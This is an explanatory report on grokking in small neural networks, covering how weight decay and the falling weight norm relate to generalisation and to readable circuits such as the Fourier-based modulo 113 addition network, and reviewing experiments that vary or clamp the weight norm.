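# Grokking, falling weight norm and readable circuits: does pressure toward simplicity make neural networks legible?

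## Grokking, weight decay and what it means to read a network

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears when neural networks are trained. A network answers its training examples correctly early on, keeps failing on other examples, and much later becomes highly accurate on those too. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the pattern in small networks that filled in arithmetic tables. Power and colleagues had presented an early version of the work at a workshop in 2021.

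Other researchers later reverse-engineered some of these networks and found an algorithm that they could write down and check. In the best-known case, a network that adds modulo 113, training included a penalty on large weights, and the weights shrank as the network moved from stored answers to a general rule. Concluding from such cases that pressure toward simple solutions produces networks that people can read involves several claims, and we need some terms to tell them apart.

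### Weights, loss and weight decay

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The networks in the 2022 experiments had about 400,000 weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of error on the training examples.

When a network chooses its answer from a fixed list, it computes a number called a logit for each candidate and picks the candidate with the largest. Each candidate's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The loss can therefore keep falling after every answer is right, because scaling up the logits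 raises the probabilities of the correct answers.

Training loss is this average over the examples used to adjust the weights. Test loss is the same average over examples the experimenter held back.

The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has norm 5. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write it as an extra term in the loss:

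L(θ) = L_cross-entropy(θ) + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their norm, and the constant α sets how strongly the extra term penalizes a large norm. The slope of that term with respect to each weight is α times the weight, so each training step removes a fixed fraction of the weight.

Many grokking experiments use the optimiser AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate operation instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but not under optimisers that rescale the step for each weight. Kim (2026) derives different effects for them in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. At the settings that Power and colleagues used most often (learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1), AdamW multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight that received no other updates would lose about 63% of its size in a thousand steps.

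### The discovery on small tables

Each task was a table of equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is some operation. One task used division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The experimenters trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as a bare symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations.

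On division, accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. A delay like this was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, the two accuracies rose nearly together, so there was no grokking. On one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% when the training share was about 25 to 30%. On some tables, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

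Power and colleagues then compared ways of training on the rearrangement task and found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, relative to most of the alternatives. A variant that pulled the weights back toward their random starting values instead of toward zero also helped, but less. They took this to mean that a preference for weights near zero accounts for only part of the benefit.

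The most dramatic curve in the original grokking paper comes from a million-step run on division. According to the appendix, this run used no weight decay, because the researchers wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. The original example of grokking therefore did not depend on weight decay. But the same paper does link weight decay to readability. It plots the output weights of networks trained on modular addition, and some plots show the numbers arranged in a circle. The structure was more apparent in networks trained with weight decay.

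### Memorising and generalising

Addition modulo 5 is small enough to show in a single table. Suppose a network trains on the twenty filled cells below, and the experimenter holds back the five marked with a question mark.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

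A memorising solution amounts to twenty separate entries. It returns 1 for 2 + 4 because that cell was in the training set, and for 2 + 3, which was not, it returns whatever the stored entries add up to. A generalising solution computes the rule by starting at a on a five-hour clock, moving forward b hours and reading off the position. Both get all twenty training examples right, so their answers can differ only on the held-back cells. Each new training example requires another entry in the memorising solution but no change to the generalising one.

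Varma and colleagues use that difference to explain grokking. A circuit, in their account, is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. A network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit at once, and both can contribute to its logits. Cross-entropy pushes the weights up, since larger logits lower the loss, while weight decay pushes them down. This balance favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces larger logits for a given weight norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to form, the network memorises first and switches to the generalising circuit later. In a toy simulation, the delay before generalisation disappeared when both circuits formed at the same speed, and test loss stayed high when the generalising circuit was the less efficient one.

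In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the change is visible in the weights. They trained a small network on 1,200 strings of thirty ones and zeros. The network had to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones, and the other twenty-seven digits were irrelevant. While the network was memorising, it had large weights on all thirty digits. By the time it answered unseen strings correctly, the weights on the irrelevant digits had fallen almost to zero, and a chart of the weights showed which digits mattered.

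### Three grades of readable

Few networks are as plain as that one, and people use "readable" for quite different achievements.

The least demanding is a stated algorithm, in which someone studies the network and proposes, in words or equations, what it computes. This is useful but easy to get wrong. Pearce and colleagues trained one small network, without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising, yet its weights still had regular periodic patterns. An observer relying on those patterns would have concluded that the network was using a rule that it was not. Careful teams can also disagree. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points to two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same model in ways that cannot both be true.

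A tested algorithm must also predict what the weights should look like, what values should appear inside the network on a given input, and what should happen when an experimenter deletes a part. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the network that adds modulo 113. They proposed that it works with sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. When they deleted those frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted the other 95% instead, it improved slightly. In a full test of this kind, the proposed circuit should keep behaving like the whole network when the experimenter makes matching deletions in both, and it should contain no idle parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such criteria are in tension and that there may be no circuit that meets them all. In this report, "readable" without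 further qualification means readable as a tested algorithm.

The strictest grade is a compact proof, which uses the explanation to guarantee a level of accuracy with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. The paper's explanation is that the networks give far more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A proof that used part of this explanation needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. One that relied more on it needed about 2 million and guaranteed at least 70.2%.

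The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. It cannot rule out that small unexplained remainders in different parts of a network combine in the most damaging way. This makes the method a hard test of understanding, since a vague explanation gives either a long proof or a useless bound. Only small networks have passed this test. As of 2025, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody knew how to get informative bounds of this kind for much larger ones.

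### From small weights to readable networks

Tests cover only a sample of the inputs a trained network will meet, and they can't distinguish a memorised answer from a computed one unless they include inputs on which the two would differ. If pressure toward simplicity reliably made networks readable, developers could make inspection easier by changing a training setting. If it does not, a network could be simple and accurate but still unreadable.

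Some people are hopeful that pressure toward simplicity makes networks readable. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that deep learning succeeds by searching for simple, compositional algorithms, and it cites grokking as direct evidence that networks contain algorithm-like structures. To conclude from this that networks in general are readable, one must also assume that weight decay lowers the norm, that a low norm means a simple solution, that people can read simple solutions, and that all of this carries over to large models.

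Weight decay lowers the norm almost by construction. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths of decay, on arithmetic modulo 97. No run grokked at the two weakest settings. Every run grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, and at 0.1 the paper's measure of weight size dropped from 13,419 when the network had memorised to 1,942 after it generalised. Three runs grokked at strength 2.0 and none at 5.0, even though the weights at 5.0 ended up smaller than at any setting where grokking occurred, so small weights do not guarantee a generalising solution. Researchers disagree about whether the fall in norm causes generalisation in the runs that do grok. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) identifies weight decay as the dominant control on whether and when grokking happens, while *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026)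 presents a model in which the delay before generalisation persists without weight decay.

A low weight norm is weaker evidence of a simple solution than it seems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three things that "simple" can mean when applied to an explanation: few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates it. The weight norm measures none of these, and it can change even when what the network computes does not. If neurons pass on positive totals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves every answer the same but generally changes the norm. The way the weights are written can also affect whether a network generalises. Pearce and colleagues found that their network for addition modulo 67 did not generalise, even with weight decay, until they wrote at least one of its two blocks of weights as a product of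 smaller blocks. The generalising solution used few frequencies, but its weights had a high norm when multiplied out into single blocks, so a penalty applied directly to those blocks would have counted against it.

A simple solution isn't necessarily easy to read, either. In the task with ones and zeros, the clean chart came from a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which tends to drive unneeded weights to zero. The more common penalty on the weights' squares also favors small weights. But according to the paper, it led to many small weights and redundant neurons on the same task, which left much more for a reader to sort out.

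For large models, the inference is an extrapolation. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a small network with a single task, and that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder problems. The definition of grokking also needs adjusting for large models, because it assumes one task with a fixed set of training examples. To look for something similar in language model training, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) had to replace the usual split between training and test examples with one based on what had already appeared in the model's training text.

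## A case study: the network that adds modulo 113

Much of the argument that grokking produces readable networks goes back to one small network. Nanda and colleagues trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, worked out how it did so, and used the explanation to follow its change from memorising to generalising. A few months before their paper, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) described the same project on the AI Alignment Forum in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. The post includes some observations and open questions that the paper leaves out.

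### The network and its training

The network is a transformer, the design that underlies current language models. Its input is three symbols, a, b and an equals sign. A table of weights called the embedding converts each symbol into 128 numbers. Four attention heads then copy information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. There, each of 512 neurons computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A last set of weights converts the neurons' values into 113 logits.

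There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The experimenters trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Each training step was one epoch, a full pass through the training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs and reached nearly 100% only after about epoch 10,000. Four more runs from other random starting weights also grokked, though not at exactly the same time.

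### Adding numbers by rotation

The algorithm represents each number as an angle. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, the number a is a turn of a marks. A turn of a marks followed by a turn of b marks ends at the mark for a + b modulo 113, because every 113 marks complete a full turn. This also works if each unit is worth k marks instead of one. The angle for a is then w·a, where w = 2πk/113, a full turn is 2π, and k is called the frequency.

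A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine. An internal quantity that varies with the input number as a cosine or sine is called a Fourier feature. The calculation for one frequency has three steps.

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The embedding has separate entries for every number, so it can simply store these values.

2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

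   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. Score every candidate answer c by how close its angle is to the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output weights can store them. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the scores to get the logit for c. Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication, and later papers often call it the Clock algorithm.

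Arithmetic modulo 7 is small enough to follow by hand. For example, 3 + 5 is 8, which is 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 5 becomes 257.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of about 0.62 and a sine of about 0.78 for the sum. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The table shows the scores from step 3 at all three frequencies available modulo 7.

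| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, followed by two wrong answers at 0.62. Those two wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so adding the scores across frequencies cancels the differences and gives every wrong answer the same total.

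With 113 numbers, a single frequency leaves the right answer nearly tied with a wrong one. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores about 0.9985, against 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 puts its angle only 1/113 of a turn short of a whole number of turns. Every frequency has a near-tie like this at some distance, because 113 is prime. Adding frequency 35 breaks this one, since it scores −0.99 at a distance of 8. Both frequencies score highly at a distance of 16, but frequency 52 is negative there. The trained network uses five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

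The margin also affects how large the weights have to be. To give the right answer a probability of 99% using frequency 14 alone, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 3,400, whereas with the five waves, multiplying each by 3 is enough. Large multipliers generally require large weights, so weight decay penalizes the single-frequency version more.

Step 2 is awkward for a network because it requires multiplying two waves, and networks mostly add up weighted numbers. This network multiplies in two places. An attention head calculates what share to copy from each position and multiplies that share by the information it copies. In two of the four heads, both factors vary at the same frequency, so the result contains products of waves. The other two heads mostly enlarge the waves in the embedding. Nanda and colleagues suspect this makes up for weight decay, which keeps the embedding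 small.

The neurons produce products as well. If a neuron's inputs add up to 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb), setting the negative totals to zero bends the shape of the wave, and Nanda and Lieberum give this approximation for the output:

0.71 + 0.695·cos(wa) + 0.695·cos(wb) + 0.43·cos(wa)·cos(wb)

The last term is a product of the kind that step 2 needs.

### Evidence that the network works this way

Nobody designed the network to use waves, and Nanda did not know the algorithm before finding it in the weights. Early in the project, Lieberum noticed that the weights and internal values rose and fell at regular intervals as the input number increased. A Fourier transform was a natural tool for studying this pattern because it rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves. The transform is a change of basis, so it describes the same numbers along different directions and loses no information.

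In the new basis, most of the embedding is close to zero. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The logits depend on both inputs, so they have 12,769 possible wave components, but only 20 are of significant size.

Regular patterns can mislead, as they did in the small network that Pearce and colleagues trained without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues therefore checked whether the weights carry out the steps of the algorithm. If the network carries out step 3, the weights between the neurons and the logits should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. An approximation using only those ten differs from the full weights by less than 0.55% of their size.

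Step 2 also makes a more exact prediction, that along each cosine direction the neurons should pass on cos(wa)·cos(wb) minus sin(wa)·sin(wb), with equal coefficients. At frequency 14, the measured coefficients are 44.6 and 43.6. The largest mismatch is at frequency 52, where they are 60.5 and 65.5. Across the ten directions, the predicted form accounts for between 93% and 98% of the variation. A weighted sum of the five waves cos(w(a+b−c)), with only the five weights adjustable, accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits over all pairs of inputs and all candidate answers.

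Most individual neurons follow the same pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula using sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explains more than 85% of the neuron's variation. The researchers grouped these neurons by frequency and found that each group, such as the 44 neurons for frequency 14, connects to the logits almost entirely through waves of its own frequency. The other 79 neurons fit the formula less well. Nanda and Lieberum describe one cluster that is active on every input and has no particular frequency, and say they are not sure why it is useful.

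Fits like these show that the description matches the network's internal values, but a part can match without affecting the answers. Deleting parts tests their effect directly. The network's normal test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised it significantly. The table shows the effects of some of the other changes.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
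|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete every frequency except the key ones from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten key directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability yields a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Several of the other changes improved the loss, which shows that what the explanation leaves out was not helping. If the real computation had been in the unexplained 5% of the logits, deleting that 5% would have raised the loss. The improvements have no practical value, because the network already gave the right answer a probability of more than 0.999999.

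### Three phases of training

The researchers had saved copies of the network throughout training. Once they knew the key frequencies, they could measure how far the circuit had developed in each copy.

They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the cosines and sines of w(a+b) at the key frequencies. It is low when the circuit can produce right answers by itself. Excluded loss, which they calculated on the training examples, is the loss after removing only the key frequencies. It is low when the network can answer those examples without the circuit. They reasoned that memorised answers should be spread thinly over thousands of wave components, so removing a few would hardly affect them.

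With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls | rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | begins to fall | rises | falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | falls sharply |

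During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, training loss and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises, which means that correct answers on the training examples depend more and more on the circuit. The generalising solution takes over gradually, without reducing accuracy on the training examples.

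Test loss stays high in this phase because the memorising solution still makes an arbitrary contribution to the logits on unseen pairs, which outweighs the circuit's. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies in these intermediate networks, accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Test accuracy rises suddenly during cleanup, as the memorising solution disappears.

However, the circuit does not grow at an even pace. Nanda and Lieberum used a measure much like restricted loss and saw it drop abruptly between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000, slightly ahead of test loss. In their account, the end of the circuit's growth overlaps with the removal of the memorised solution, so the boundary between circuit formation and cleanup is partly a matter of judgment.

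*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) also finds the algorithm in the weights before the network generalises. Its networks had no attention heads, and some were trained on labels so noisy that accuracy never rose above 0.40%. The researchers read the positions of the waves from the weights, built an idealised network with the same positions, and got 95.8% accuracy. The same method recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had memorised their examples but not yet generalised. The researchers supplied the idealised networks' clean structure, so the result shows that the weights contained the necessary information, but not that the original networks were using it.

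### What the weights do in each phase

Nanda and Lieberum report that the total size of the weights rises a lot during memorisation, because the pressure to fit the examples is then much stronger than weight decay. Their explanation of what happens once the two pressures balance resembles the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, but they add that partial regularities can lead the network toward the rule. For example, using the fact that a + b equals b + a nearly halves the number of entries to store. Once the circuit is strong enough, weight decay removes the remaining entries.

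This story is plausible, but the curves alone cannot establish it. Nanda and Lieberum point out that between about epochs 1,000 and 3,000, the weights into and out of the neurons shrink until they match the other blocks of weights in size. Shifting size from one block to the next can leave every answer unchanged, as in the earlier example of doubling and halving, and the sum of squares is smallest when the blocks are equal in size. Some of the early fall in norm could therefore come from evening out the blocks and have nothing to do with the algorithm.

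In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a two-layer network without attention that grokked addition modulo 23 with weight decay of 2. It too memorised first, but at that point it was also right on unseen pairs if the same two numbers appeared in reverse order in the training set. It was wrong on the other unseen pairs. This fits the idea that the network uses the symmetry of addition as an early shortcut.

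But the weight norm kept growing through the next stage, while test loss dropped sharply. He and colleagues still attribute the improvement to weight decay. Each neuron began with a mixture of frequencies, and weight decay trimmed the weaker ones even as the strongest grew. Weight decay became the dominant force only from around step 10,000, after the sharp drop in test loss had ended. Weight decay can apparently help a network generalise while its total norm is rising. A falling norm, as seen in the modulo 113 network, may often accompany grokking without being necessary for it.

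Nanda and colleagues also trained the network with no weight decay. In a typical run it memorised the training examples but never generalised, and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. A small amount of weight decay was enough to produce grokking if training continued for longer. Nanda and Lieberum report that the network took 60 times as long to grok with a weight decay of 0.01 as with a weight decay of 1. Both results are specific to this network and task, and other networks have grokked without weight decay.

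### The same algorithm under other settings

The four additional runs with the original settings also used Fourier multiplication. Each had three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it, as in the main run.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised immediately. The networks that generalised immediately had no long period of memorisation, but they used the same algorithm. The weighted sum of waves explained between 96% and 99% of the variation in the logits of the networks trained on 60%, 70% and 90% of the pairs, at least as much as in the network that grokked. The figure was 64% for the network trained on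 80%, which used only two key frequencies. So a network can be readable in this sense without having grokked. All of these networks were trained with weight decay, so the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the task.

Changing the modulus also moved the boundary. With modulus 53, networks with a weight decay of 1 never generalised, but they grokked when the researchers raised it to 5. The researchers suspect that memorising so few pairs requires little weight, so a stronger penalty is needed before the network favours the rule. With modulus 401, where 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs, the network learned the rule from the start at every weight decay they tried.

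In the most informative variations, the researchers replaced weight decay with another method, such as dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. The networks grokked in all three runs with 20% dropout and all three with 50%, but they were harder to read. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the embedding is on a few frequencies, from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for strong concentration. It was between 0.62 and 0.80 for the one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40% or more of the pairs, but between 0.19 and 0.26 with dropout. The sum of waves explained 71% to 74% of the variation in the logits with 20% dropout and 86% to 89% with 50%.

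These networks answered at least 99.6% of unseen pairs correctly, and the same formula still described much of what they did. However, they largely lacked a tidy list of key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the networks may have needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it computes. Grokking and high accuracy did not guarantee the clean structure of the original network. In this small comparison, weight decay seems to have contributed to that structure.

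The other replacement was a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and no network grokked under it. Pearce and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty to get their clean chart on the task with thirty ones and zeros. It may have worked there because only three digits matter, so a good solution has many weights at exactly zero. A wave has a nonzero value at nearly every number, so it looks sparse only after a Fourier transform. Nanda and colleagues guess that the penalty pushed the network toward the wrong kind of sparsity. However, in Lin and Wang's *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a differently built network does grok addition modulo 97 under such a penalty.

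### What one case can establish

The modulo 113 network is good evidence that people can sometimes recover an algorithm they did not expect from a trained network and test it in detail. Nanda calls this the project's main contribution in a self-review now at the top of the post by Nanda and Lieberum. The modulo 113 network is much weaker evidence about networks in general.

Even for this network, the explanation is incomplete. The paper shows what the neurons produce at each key frequency but does not fully explain how they produce it, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) says the neuron layer remained a black box after this work. Later researchers also found networks that solve the same task with a different algorithm. The explanation also covers only the network at epoch 40,000. When Nanda continued training, the network changed slightly around epoch 43,000. Training loss fell,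 test loss rose, and the network began to draw information from the equals sign. He did not know why, and analysed the earlier version.

The description also fits less closely in slightly larger networks. In five two-layer networks, the weighted sum of waves explained between 84% and 92% of the variation in the logits. That is still a good fit, but these networks are tiny and only add. Nanda and colleagues stress how much manual work it took to analyse the one-layer network, and leave open whether all the sophisticated behaviour of large models has an explanation that people could understand.

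The researchers could calculate restricted and excluded loss only after training the network and finding its key frequencies, so these measures can reconstruct how a circuit formed but could not have predicted the jump in accuracy. They say they have no general way to predict when it will come. What the measures show also depends on the task. Lin and Wang adapted them to a network that judges whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). In four runs, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole delay, which lasted thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. On that task, the measure showed hardly any period in which memorised answers masked a working circuit.

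In his self-review, Nanda considers the result overrated in some respects and says the techniques are too specific to modular addition and Fourier transforms to be very useful on real models. He describes grokking as a fragile state that appears when the settings are just right and training repeats the same data many times. He also thinks people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model, and says the project had picked, half by accident, a problem where this kind of analysis was unusually easy.

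In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had turned away from trying to understand models completely. The team now concentrates on work it can check on current models, using tasks connected to specific safety goals.

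## Experiments on training: does the falling weight norm cause the change?

As the modulo 113 network generalised, its weight norm fell, and without weight decay the network never generalised. Nanda and colleagues took runs like these as evidence that weight decay is necessary for grokking. But weight decay could help in a way that has little to do with the norm, which could fall as a side effect. To test whether the falling norm causes generalisation, researchers have changed the norm directly, held it constant, and trained networks whose norm rises.

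### Changing the size of the starting weights

The case for the norm as the cause begins with *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). Liu and colleagues trained a network at different fixed norms by rescaling its weights after every step. Training loss was high at very small norms and close to zero at all larger ones, forming an L-shaped curve. Test loss was low only in a middle band and rose on both sides, forming a U. At norms above the band, a network can therefore fit its training examples and still fail on unseen ones.

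On this account, grokking happens when training starts above the band. The network soon fits its training examples, and the slope of the training loss drops almost to zero. From then on, weight decay does most of the moving. If it removes a fraction γ of every weight at each step, a network with starting norm w₀ has a norm of about w₀·e^(−γt) after t steps. It reaches the band, at norm w_c, after

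t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

A network that starts at twice w_c needs about 690 steps if γ is 0.001, and about 6,900 if γ is 0.0001.

Liu and colleagues first tried this on a small network trained to imitate another network's outputs. When they doubled its random starting weights, it did not generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and sooner with more. When they halved the starting weights, it generalised quickly at every weight decay setting.

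They then produced grokking on data where it doesn't normally appear. They trained a network with enlarged starting weights on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. It fitted those images quickly and improved on unseen ones much later. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted its 1,000 training reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise only around step 1,000. A network that predicted a property of molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size, showed a sharp drop in test loss around step 10,000. With ordinary starting weights, none of the three tasks showed a clear delay.

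Arithmetic produces grokking even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the right norm depends on how the network represents its inputs. When the numbers have random representations, the later layers have to sort roughly p² separate cases for addition modulo p. Once the representations are in a useful order, there are only about p cases and smaller weights are enough, so weights that were a reasonable size for the early representation are now too large. Images differ because the raw pixels are already a fairly good representation.

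Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse on the modulo 113 transformer. They reduced its starting weights to 0.8 of their usual size and held the norm there throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, so the delay nearly disappeared. In ordinary runs on the same task, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly a hundredfold range, as the formula predicts.

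The theory fits most of these results well, but not all. The molecule network grokked with no weight decay, so something else must have moved it toward a generalising solution. Liu and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularisation, a preference built into the training process itself. The digit network also generalised sooner than the formula predicts when weight decay was very low. In the abstract of the 2022 preprint, Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between the training and test curves "the cause" of grokking. In the abstract of the conference version (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023), they more carefully call the dependence on the norm "a cause".

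### Holding the norm at a chosen value

Changing the starting weights is an indirect test, because the norm can still change during training. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the norm for most of training. Their main network had two layers and no attention, and learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the pairs.

They first let the network train freely and recorded its norm when test accuracy reached 90%. The norm was about 55 to 56 whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. With a stronger weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to generalise sevenfold but left the norm at about 49. These results make it look as though the norm has to fall to a particular value before the network can generalise.

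The researchers tested this by clamping the norm. Once a network had memorised its training examples, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. The clamped and free runs started from the same weights and used the same training pairs. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise, from 16 runs at each setting.

| Held norm, relative to the usual value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
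|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm they were held at, so there was no threshold they had to reach. But the norm had a large effect on how long they took. For ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one, the delay was roughly proportional to e^(7.5ρ), so each additional tenth of the usual norm about doubled it. Over the whole table, the delay grew about 19-fold at the lower learning rate, less than the formula predicts, because growth slowed at the highest norms. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

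At the lower learning rate, the networks held at 1.30 generalised late. None did so within 20,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues say that in an earlier report they had mistaken this delay for prevention. Most of those networks had generalised by 30,000 steps, and all of them did when allowed 160,000.

Several checks support the conclusion that the norm itself mattered. Holding the norm at exactly its usual value caused no real delay, so the repeated rescaling did not cause the delay. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because the norm drifted back. The same pattern appeared at moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71, with exponents between 7.1 and 7.9. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 did not generalise in the time allowed, which suggests that the weights can also be too small.

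Truong and colleagues' claim that no amount of weight decay reproduces the slow runs at high norm looks too strong. The comparison behind it used only weight decay of 1 or more. Elsewhere they report that freely trained networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as in the runs held at 1.15. Ordinary training therefore seems able to reach at least some of the high-norm range.

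The clamping experiments are the best evidence that the norm affects grokking, but they are also evidence that a network can generalise without a falling norm. AdamW's weight decay shrinks all the blocks of weights by the same fraction, and the clamp scales them back up, so weight decay has almost no effect of its own in these runs. The norm does not fall after the initial adjustment either, yet the networks still generalise.

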